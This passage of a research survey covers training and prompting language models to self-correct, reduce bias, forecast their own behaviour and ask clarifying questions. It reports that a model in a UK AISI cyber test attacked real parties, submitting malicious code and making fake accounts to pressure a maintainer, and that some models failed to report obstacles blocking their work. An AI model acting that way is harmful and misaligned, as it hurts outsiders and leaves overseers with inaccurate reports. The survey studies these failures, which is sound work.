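Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α at 2, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2 points, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and leaving an answer alone changes nothing. The two rewards and the bonus add up to (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so when α is above 1, a model could increase its total reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That does not seem to have happened on the maths problems, where first-answer accuracy rose to 60.0%.

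The second attempt then raised accuracy to 64.4%. The team describes this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Almost all of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On a programming test, however, training made Gemini 1.0 Pro much better at fixing its mistakes. It corrected its first program on 15.2% of problems, up from 7.9% before training.

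Ma, Wang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in *S2R*. They first fine-tuned a model on carefully chosen examples of checking and correcting, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

In 2026, the TerminalBench researchers found another way to train on a model's own mistakes. A small "student" model works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger "teacher" model then takes over the same session, with instructions to check the solution, repair any error and check again. The researchers keep only sessions that end in success, remove the special instructions, and fine-tune the student on the teacher's part alone, so it learns what to do next after work like its own.

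They compared this with the usual method, in which the student imitates the teacher's work from start to finish. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt. The students were not trained on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

| Student model | Test | Untrained | Teacher's full sessions | Teacher continues student's work |
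|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method did better in all six comparisons and largely avoided the losses on software repair that came with imitating full sessions. Part of the gain on TerminalBench came from better first solutions, which improved by 5.5 points on average even though the student models had trained only on what came after them. The net gain between first and final solution also grew by 7.2 points, and fewer than 2% of solutions went from right to wrong.

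To test whether the student's own mistakes mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on sessions that different models had begun. It solved 33.3% of tasks after training on sessions it had begun itself and 29.2% after training on sessions the teacher had begun. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because each condition had only three runs, with a spread of one to three points between runs. The method depends on official tests to identify successful sessions, so developers can use it only for tasks that have a reliable check.

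## Reflection on bias, harm and the model's own conduct

A coding agent can run a test, and a model can recheck a sum, but neither has an equally definite way to check whether an answer is prejudiced or an action is harmful. For these faults, developers usually write the standard as a principle or an instruction and rely on the model to apply it.

### Revision against written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used critique and revision to train a less harmful assistant. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and after that to rewrite the reply without those faults. In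 the new reply, the model advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers repeated this cycle several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution".

Users never saw the drafts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final revisions so that it would give the better reply the first time. In a second stage, a model judged pairs of replies against the principles, and the researchers used its choices as the reward for reinforcement learning. People still rated replies for helpfulness, but not for harmfulness.

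The critique prompt is worded as if the reply has a fault, like the "find problems" prompts that made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers. Here the first replies typically were harmful, so the wording was usually accurate and there were few good replies to make worse. The same prompt might do more damage if it followed every reply in ordinary use.

Crowdworkers compared replies from different models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Repeated revision made replies progressively less harmful, and writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model to models trained on human labels of harm. This may be partly because the researchers asked them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the crowdworkers who had rated the older models' replies had rewarded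 evasion.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the better of two replies in conversations that the researchers had written. On an initial set of 221 pairs, models chose correctly well over 90% of the time. This is evidence that models can recognise harm in prepared examples, but they may be worse at recognising it in their own replies.

### Instructions to avoid bias

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler method, adding a sentence to the question that told the model to avoid bias and stereotypes. In another version, the model also wrote out how it might do so before it answered. They call this self-correction, although the model had no first answer to correct. They compared separate attempts with and without the instruction.

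One experiment used questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) whose text does not give enough information to answer them, so the right answer is "can't be determined". On the benchmark's bias score, 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer matches a negative stereotype. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the instruction lowered the score by about 43%, and the instruction plus reasoning lowered it by about 84%. The model's accuracy stayed high on versions of the questions that included the missing fact, so it had not simply learned to answer "can't be determined" every time.

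In a second experiment, the model filled in pronouns in sentences about jobs, such as one about a nurse whose shift was ending. Without an instruction, its use of female pronouns was moderately correlated with the real share of women in each job. The correlation fell to about 0 when the researchers told it to avoid gender bias and had it reason before answering, and rose to nearly 1 when they told it to match employment statistics. The model could therefore follow either idea of fairness, but the researchers had to specify which one.

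In the third experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked models for advice on admitting students to a law school class and changed only the student's race. Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. The researchers note that some people may want this outcome as a remedy for past injustice, but the instruction was to ignore race, so the model over-corrected. The effect also depended on how much training on human feedback the model had received. With the instruction alone, the gap ranged from 15 points against Black students after the least training to 10 points in their favour after the most. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that removes bias from one model will remove it from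 another.

### Better answers without recognition

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that models follow instructions to avoid stereotypes without recognising what was wrong with their earlier answers. They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on BBQ questions whose text does not give enough information to answer them, and on RealToxicity, where the task is to continue a passage without making it toxic. The models revised their answers over five rounds, guided by a general instruction, written feedback from another model, or both.

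The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B. The first three rows give the percentage of unbiased answers, and the last gives a toxicity score, where lower is better.

| Test | No self-correction | Instruction | Instruction and reasoning | Outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, age | 58.6 | 87.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| BBQ, disability | 69.4 | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| BBQ, religion | 89.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 |
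| RealToxicity | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

The answers clearly improved, so the researchers tested whether the models could recognise the faults. For BBQ, they asked the model to name the stereotyped group in each question. In four of the six bias categories they examined, Mistral did worse with the self-correction conversation in view than when asked directly. For RealToxicity, they took two continuations from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Mistral did better with the conversation in view than without it, but its accuracy was below the share of texts that revision had made less toxic. The researchers argue that if a model had revised by recognising toxicity, its accuracy would have been at least as high as that share.

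Neither test is decisive. A model only has to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer to get a BBQ question right, which it can do without identifying the group the stereotype is about. In the toxicity test, the share of improved texts is based on the first and last rounds, but the model had to compare two continuations picked at random from the series. Those could be almost equally toxic, which makes the choice harder.

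The researchers also measured how similar the models' activations were to those for text that represents a good response, such as a non-toxic continuation. On RealToxicity, removing the outside feedback from Mistral's prompt did not change this similarity, and they conclude that models can't use such feedback effectively. But Mistral's toxicity score with feedback was about half its score with the instruction alone, so the feedback must have affected the output in a way that the similarity measure did not capture.

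The results support the narrower conclusion that small models can produce less biased and less toxic text without reliably identifying the bias or toxicity. A corrected answer is therefore not evidence that the model will identify the same fault elsewhere.

### Repeated instructions

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, although the two papers share a lead author. They repeated instructions of this kind for up to ten rounds with Zephyr-7B, another small model. Its answers improved, then largely stopped changing after one round on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and after about six rounds of rewriting toxic text.

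Their explanation is that the instruction activates a moral "concept" in the model, which makes its answers less variable. In symbols,

p(answer | conversation) = Σ_c p(answer | c, conversation) · p(c | conversation)

where c is either a moral or an immoral concept. As the moral concept becomes more probable, the answers that go with it make up more of the total. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024), the team also found that calibration improved. The model was underconfident at first, and its confidence moved closer to its actual accuracy over the rounds.

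The two sets of findings are largely compatible, because answers can improve and stabilise whether or not the model recognises what was wrong with them. The formula for repeated revision predicts the same levelling off in any model whose fix and break rates stay constant. The activations also converged when the researchers gave immoral instructions in every round, but in a toxic direction. The moral shift that the paper calls irreversible lasts only while the instructions stay the same, since a single immoral instruction after several moral ones immediately made the activations more toxic. The model seems to have been following its instructions rather than learning to recognise toxicity.

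One paper interprets the activations as moral concepts, while the other interprets them as superficial associations between words. A probe trained on comments labelled as toxic could respond to rude words as easily as to harm, so the measurements don't show which interpretation is right.

### Forecasting its own behaviour

A user might ask an agent what it would do in some situation before letting it act. The answer helps only if it predicts what the agent then does. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well 18 models predicted their own behavior on nine kinds of question. In the simplest kind, they sampled a model's answers to a prompt and to an edited version of it, and recorded whether the most common answer changed. In a separate prompt, they showed the model both versions and asked whether the edit would change its answer.

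In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would not change.

The paper also describes several failures by Claude Opus 4.7, chosen as illustrations:

| Question | Forecast | Result in five attempts |
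|---|---|---|
| Would adding variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" change whether its code uses a loop? | No | Yes, from two attempts with a loop to five |
| How likely is its code to call one of a list of built-in functions? | 92% | 20% |
| Which part of a maths prompt affects its answer most? | An instruction to give a smaller number | The request for an answer in hours |
| How likely is it to answer a certain BBQ question correctly? | 60% | 0% |

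In the third case, the model had never followed the instruction to give a smaller number, so removing it changed nothing. The fourth question described a straight man who spent a long time trying on clothes while a gay man stood and watched, and asked who was uninterested in fashion. The correct answer in the key is the gay man, but Opus 4.7 chose "not enough information" every time, apparently discounting the evidence in the text to avoid the stereotype. In its forecast, it mentioned that it might lean towards "not enough information", but still put its chance of being right at 60%.

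A high score on these tests can be misleading. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always forecasting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that knows only how often each outcome occurs:

skill = score of the model's forecasts − score of the simple rule

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the models' forecasts contained some information, but not much. Comparing that score with a maximum of 1 is too harsh, because even perfect forecasts in the 5% example would have a skill of only 0.05. More capable models were not consistently better. Some smaller models showed more skill than several leading ones when forecasting whether an edit would change their answers.

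Training improved the forecasts. The researchers had another model write edits to prompts from about 100 public datasets, checked whether each edit changed the target model's answer, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct forecasts. After training on a mixture of question types, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B all had higher average skill on datasets not used in training. Training on one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on longer simulated conversations with agents helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

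Most of the improvement may reflect better general knowledge of how language models behave, rather than knowledge that only the model itself could have. After training, Qwen could forecast Llama's behaviour better than Llama could forecast its own. A model that had learned to observe its own workings should have had an advantage when forecasting itself, but this appeared only in some comparisons, such as one between Qwen and GPT-OSS. Developers can learn what a model will do more reliably by running the prompt several times, provided the trial is safe and cheap.

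### Moral judgement and action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

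Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain them. Other developers' models gave similar results, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

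If a model judges an act harmful when asked separately, that is therefore weak evidence that it will refrain. Models can similarly recognise that a request is ambiguous and still answer without asking for clarification. Prompting the model to reflect during the task might not help either, since much of its reasoning there served to justify the attack. Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. AISI has since improved its containment and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

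An instruction can still help with a specific, known fault. When OpenAI released two new models in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI could write those instructions because its tests had revealed the problem. People who use the models in other software may need to add their own.

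## When a model should ask, and whether it does

In a sample dialogue from *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a user asks where the City-County Building is. The assistant asks which city the user means, the user replies Salt Lake City, and the assistant names the building there. This short exchange takes four steps:

1. Recognise that the request is underspecified.
2. Decide whether a question is worth its cost to the user.
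3. Choose a question that will settle what the user wants.
4. Use the reply.

A failure at either of the first two steps can produce a silent guess.

### Kinds of ambiguity

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) and *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sort underspecified requests by what the user left open. The table combines their main categories.

| Left open | Example | Possible readings |
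|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Meaning | "Please tell me about the seal." | The animal or the stamp |
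| Goal | "Help me write a report." | Any topic, length or audience |
| Criteria | "Recommend a good movie." | Any taste |

Some requests contain a contradiction or a false claim. If a user asks for a summary of *War and Peace* "without omitting anything", for example, the model has to point out the contradiction before it can help. A user's reply to a clarifying question can also be ambiguous, such as "Sort of, I guess."

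Ambiguity is very common by a strict standard. Su and Cardie note that over half of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, have several plausible answers. But one reading is often much more likely than the rest. "She's from Boston", an example from Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. Zhang and Choi found that clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on factual questions by 18 percentage points (from 22.7% to 40.8%) when every possible reading counted equally, but by only 10 points (from 51.8% to 61.8%) when they used the readings that human annotators had adopted. A model that asked about every technically ambiguous request would therefore often ask for information it could have guessed.

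### The decision rule

A question takes up the user's time and attention, so the model should ask only if the reply is likely to improve the result by more than that. *Value of Information* (2026) expresses this with a concept from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected score after the reply − expected score of acting now − cost of asking

The model asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive one.

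Suppose a right reading scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the user's reply always settles which is right. If the two possible readings have chances of 60% and 40%, answering on the likelier one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Asking is worth 1 minus its cost, so the model should ask unless the question costs more than 0.8. If the chances are 95% and 5%, answering is worth 0.9. A question that costs 0.15 would reduce the total to 0.85, so the model should just answer. In general, if the likelier reading has probability p, a question is worth asking when

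cost < 2(1 − p)

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes the same choice in terms of expected regret, which here is the average loss from acting without knowing which reading is right. The expected regret is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Whether to ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which of two folders the user wants deleted, and deleting the wrong one scores −10. The expected score for acting is then 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so asking is now well worth it, even though it lowers the score by 0.15.

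A clarifying question is worth less if the model might still answer wrongly after the user replies. In the 60/40 case, if the model is right only half the time even with the right reading, the most a question could be worth falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the model is never right, the question is worth nothing. Zhang and Choi therefore argue that general uncertainty is a poor reason to ask. The model should ask when it is unsure what the user means but could answer correctly once the user clarified.

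In practice, the model has to estimate these quantities. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent samples several questions and several actions, and asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than the best action. Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, estimates how likely each reading of a request is. The model writes a clarifying question and ten replies a user might give, and a program groups the replies that mean the same thing. In one illustration, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Four of the five simulated users meant awards won, and one meant nominations. With the scores above, an 80% chance of being right makes answering worth 0.6, so the model should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.4.

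Intent-Sim then ranks requests by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all the readings are equally likely. With GPT-3 on factual questions, asking about the 30% of requests with the highest entropy produced 49% of the gain from asking about all of them. A simpler measure, disagreement among sampled answers, did just as well there. Across six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim's AUROC for identifying the answers that clarification would improve ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63, which is modestly useful. Those models are old, but Intent-Sim also did little for GPT-5.4 in a 2026 test, where the number of wrong assumptions barely changed.

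### Alternatives to asking

A model that is unsure what the user means can also state an assumption and proceed, answer each interpretation, or decline to answer. The table compares these options for the two cases above, using illustrative penalties of 0.15 for a question, 0.1 for reading a second answer, and 0.3 for correcting a stated assumption.

| Response | 60% and 40% | 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
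| Answer without comment | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| State the assumption and answer | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| Answer both readings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 |

Stating the assumption works well because the user has to respond only if it is wrong. But if users overlook a wrong assumption half the time, then in the 60/40 case the value of stating it falls from 0.88 to 0.54, and asking is clearly better. Asking is also better when a mistake would take a lot of work to correct, for example because the agent has already sent an email or spent an hour on the wrong research.

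Answering both readings suits a request like the one about Grammy Awards, where each answer is a single number. This is less practical when a question has many readings, and Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had 4.3 on average. Declining never beats answering when there are only two readings, because the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being what the user meant. Declining makes more sense when there are many readings and the user can't reply, or when the model wouldn't know the answer under any reading.

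People also seldom asked about ambiguous wording in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compared them with language models. When they did ask about a task, they tended to act first and then check that they had done the right thing. Seldom asking is therefore a fault only when a model guesses silently and a question or a stated assumption would have served the user better.

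### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie tested whether models that can recognise ambiguity also act on it. They gave ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a test set in which annotators labelled each question as ambiguous or clear. In one prompt, they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous. In another, they asked it for an answer, then used GPT-5 nano to check whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

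When asked directly, the models often recognised 60% to 80% of the 575 ambiguous questions. But when they had to answer, none asked a clarifying question about more than roughly 5% of them.

The models recognised ambiguity less well than it looks, because they also called many of the 425 clear questions ambiguous. Without supporting documents, several models misjudged more than half of the clear questions. If a model flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones, about 61% of its flags would be correct, compared with 57.5% if it flagged at random. GPT-4 erred in the other direction, judging about 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of ambiguous ones. A model that judges ambiguity this poorly shouldn't ask a question every time it suspects a question is ambiguous.

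When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions, answers became more accurate, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear, and did not help them recognise ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the presence of passages as a sign that the question had an answer.

The 5% figure probably understates how willing the models were to ask, because the prompt told them to answer. It also doesn't show how often the models guessed at the meaning without saying so, since a reply that stated its assumption or covered several possible meanings would have counted as an answer too.

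*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 12,000 items. Having a model reason first, or showing it worked examples, only slightly improved its recognition of ambiguity and could make it overconfident.

Models ask much more often in ClarifyMT-Bench because the task is to choose between asking and answering. Luo and colleagues wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and extended each into six short dialogues with different kinds of simulated user. Asking was always the correct choice at the first turn, and nine of the ten models did so for 65% to 89% of requests. These models can therefore choose to ask when a prompt gives them that option, which suggests that the low rates of asking in ordinary question answering partly reflect a tendency to answer by default.

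However, the first turn contains no clear requests, so a model that always asked would get a perfect score. Some of the labels are also debatable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about only 27% of requests with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing," but most users would probably prefer a short overview to a question.

Luo and colleagues also report that models increasingly answer too early as a dialogue continues, but their scores may exaggerate this trend. GPT-4.1's accuracy by turn falls from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second. But another set of results shows that 72.1% of its second-turn decisions were correct, and 77.7% of 72.1% is 56.0%, close to the reported 56.9%. The lower score therefore seems to count only dialogues in which the model was right at both turns, and such a score falls even if the model's judgement stays the same. The smallest models do seem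 to get worse. At the third turn, when the simulated user had still not given a usable reply, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 20.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.7%.

### Search and coding agents

A wrong guess matters more when later work depends on it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. At each step, the agent could search the web, answer, or ask a simulated user, who gave a prepared clue if the question was relevant.

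The test covered eleven models from 2026. The best, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8%. With the ambiguities removed, they completed 71.4% and 81.0%. The tasks had 2.2 ambiguities each on average, but every model asked fewer than one question per task on average.

The researchers also compared what nine of the models did at the same set of ambiguous steps:

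| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

These differences compound over a long task. If a task has three ambiguities and the agent must get all of them right, a 56.5% chance at each gives it an 18% chance overall, while a 93.4% chance gives it 81%.

Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that the agent had noticed several candidates but did not ask the user about them. This is plausible, but agents may also have searched more at the harder steps, so the table doesn't show that searching made their guesses worse. The advantage of asking is much larger and appeared in every model, but the simulated user always had a clue that would resolve the ambiguity, which favours asking. A real user may not remember which edition of a book they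 saw.

Warning the agents about possible ambiguity raised their average F1 score for detecting it from 45.3% to 64.9% across ten models, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed far more ambiguities with the warning, yet completed slightly fewer tasks. Models often found factual errors in the request easier to detect than other kinds of ambiguity, because search results contradict them. When two people fit a description equally well, the agent may see nothing wrong with the first one it finds.

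Nearly all models in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) also asked fewer clarifying questions than the programming task required. Extended reasoning made their code more accurate but did not lead them to ask more questions.

### Choosing the question and using the reply

How often a model asks questions is a poor measure of how good those questions are. On DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question for every 14 tasks, and 89.5% of its questions led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but 60.7% of its questions led to progress.

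A good question is one whose answer could change the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Either answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the picture, but the two would not help the user equally, so the decision rule uses the expected improvement in the result rather than the amount of information gained.

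*One More Turn, Less Regret* prompts the model not to repeat a question, ask the user for the final answer, or list every possible meaning before asking.

A model can ask a good clarifying question and still answer wrongly, since it may lack the facts. When Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and the user's reply, it got nearly four in ten factual questions wrong.

### How developers train models to ask

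Tests that give no credit for a clarifying question encourage guessing, and human ratings can too. A rater usually compares two possible replies without seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that raters therefore tend to prefer a complete answer over a question, even though the answer may be based on a misreading of the request, and that training teaches the model the same preference.

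Their remedy is to score the later conversation. Suppose one user who asks about phones means landlines and another means mobile phones. An immediate answer about mobile phones satisfies one of the two, so it scores 0.5. If the model asks which they mean, simulated versions of both users reply and the model answers each. If both answers are right, the question scores 1. With k users, the score is

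score of a question = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[answer to user i is what user i wanted]

If an immediate answer and a question score the same, the researchers prefer the answer, which discourages unnecessary questions. They then train the model to make the preferred reply more likely.

When three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) always asked a clarifying question, training them on the later conversation raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points more than training them with a reward model that judged single replies. F1 here measures how closely the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

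Part of this benefit may come from the simulated users, because GPT-4 played them and knew the answer each one wanted. On questions with only one reading, Llama 2's F1 was 38.3 when it asked first and 25.4 when it answered directly. Those questions needed no clarification, so the replies may have hinted at the answer, although the researchers removed any that stated it outright.

The models learned less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking. It did somewhat better at answering directly when it had the right answer to a clear question (61.9% accuracy, compared with 55.4%).

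Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, instead reward each turn of the conversation. They start with a complete question, such as one about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. A language model removes the important details and lists them in a checklist, or rubric. The trained model sees only that a patient has chest pain, and it must ask for the rest. A larger model, the judge, plays the user, checks each question against the list and gives these rewards:

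| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about every item | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

A clarifying question about only the patient's age scores 0.8, while one that also covers medical history, onset and test results scores 1.0. The researchers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score higher than the others.

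They tested the model on AskBench, which contains 400 questions with missing details and 400 with false claims. The table shows results, in percent, for the questions with missing details.

| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 |
| First Ask Then Answer, a prompting method | 49.1 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
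| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

The trained model obtained all the missing details about three times as often as before, which is direct evidence that it learned what to ask. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because training also improved its answers to complete questions. On complete questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. A second version, trained to correct false claims, scored 99.2%, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Such a high score from such a small model suggests that the training data may have overlapped with the test. The same judge model provided the training rewards and graded the results, although the researchers report that limited checks with other judges gave similar verdicts on final answers.

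M R and colleagues separated the effect of asking questions from that of guessing better. They removed 1 to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user, rewarding it for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking. A preregistered study with 76 people also found better results with fewer questions.

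When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too soon and recovered fewer details. Its questions were also at least 20 words longer on average than the untrained model's, so the number of questions understates the effort of answering them.

### Asking too much

Telling a model to ask more can replace one fault with another. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and other models ambiguous requests and had a simulated user reply from a fixed list of preferences. By default, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer first. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the average number of faults per conversation on AmbigQA and the share of conversations with no faults. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when there is more to find out.

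| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | No faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The simple instruction to ask cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but it more than doubled the length of conversations, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. In its extra questions, the model drew ever finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled, asked for confirmation of something it had correctly inferred, or reopened a decision in different words. It also asked about formatting when the uncertainty was about facts.

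The researchers wrote the tuned prompt after reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. It produced the highest share of faultless conversations on all three test sets, though well over half of its conversations still had at least one fault. The simple instruction worked better on requests for charts than on other requests, raising the share of faultless conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. The data table limits what a chart request can mean, so there are fewer irrelevant questions the model could ask.

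These results depend on how the simulated user works. A question counts as irrelevant if it concerns anything outside the list of preferences, even if a real user would have welcomed it.

ClarifyMT-Bench contains similar evidence. At the second turn, models more often asked unnecessarily than failed to ask when they should have, although Luo and colleagues emphasise that models ask too little. When the user's first reply was vague, contradictory, wrong or off topic, the models correctly asked again 73% to 84% of the time on average. They correctly answered only 66% of the time when the user had given a precise reply, and only 44% when the user had declined to clarify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of the precise replies.

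Training can also make a model ask too often. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, it asked a question on 94.1% of the vague tasks in IN3, a set of tasks for AI agents, up from 64.7%. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. The sample of clear tasks was probably very small, perhaps eight, because every reported rate for them is a multiple of one-eighth.

However, the reward scheme would produce this effect. Every training question had either missing details or a false claim, and the model lost 2 points for answering before the last turn. It never earned a reward for answering a clear question immediately. A developer could address this by including complete questions in training and rewarding direct answers to them, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did when they favored the direct answer in a tie.

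## How clarifying questions change what users do

Most tests of whether models ask good questions use simulated users, so they can't show how real people respond to a question or to the answer that follows it. Evidence on this comes from logs of real conversations and from experiments with people.

### Friction in real conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations on the Claude website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. It found friction, defined as any event that slows the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of them. The definition covers vague requests, wrong answers, misunderstandings and rounds of clarification.

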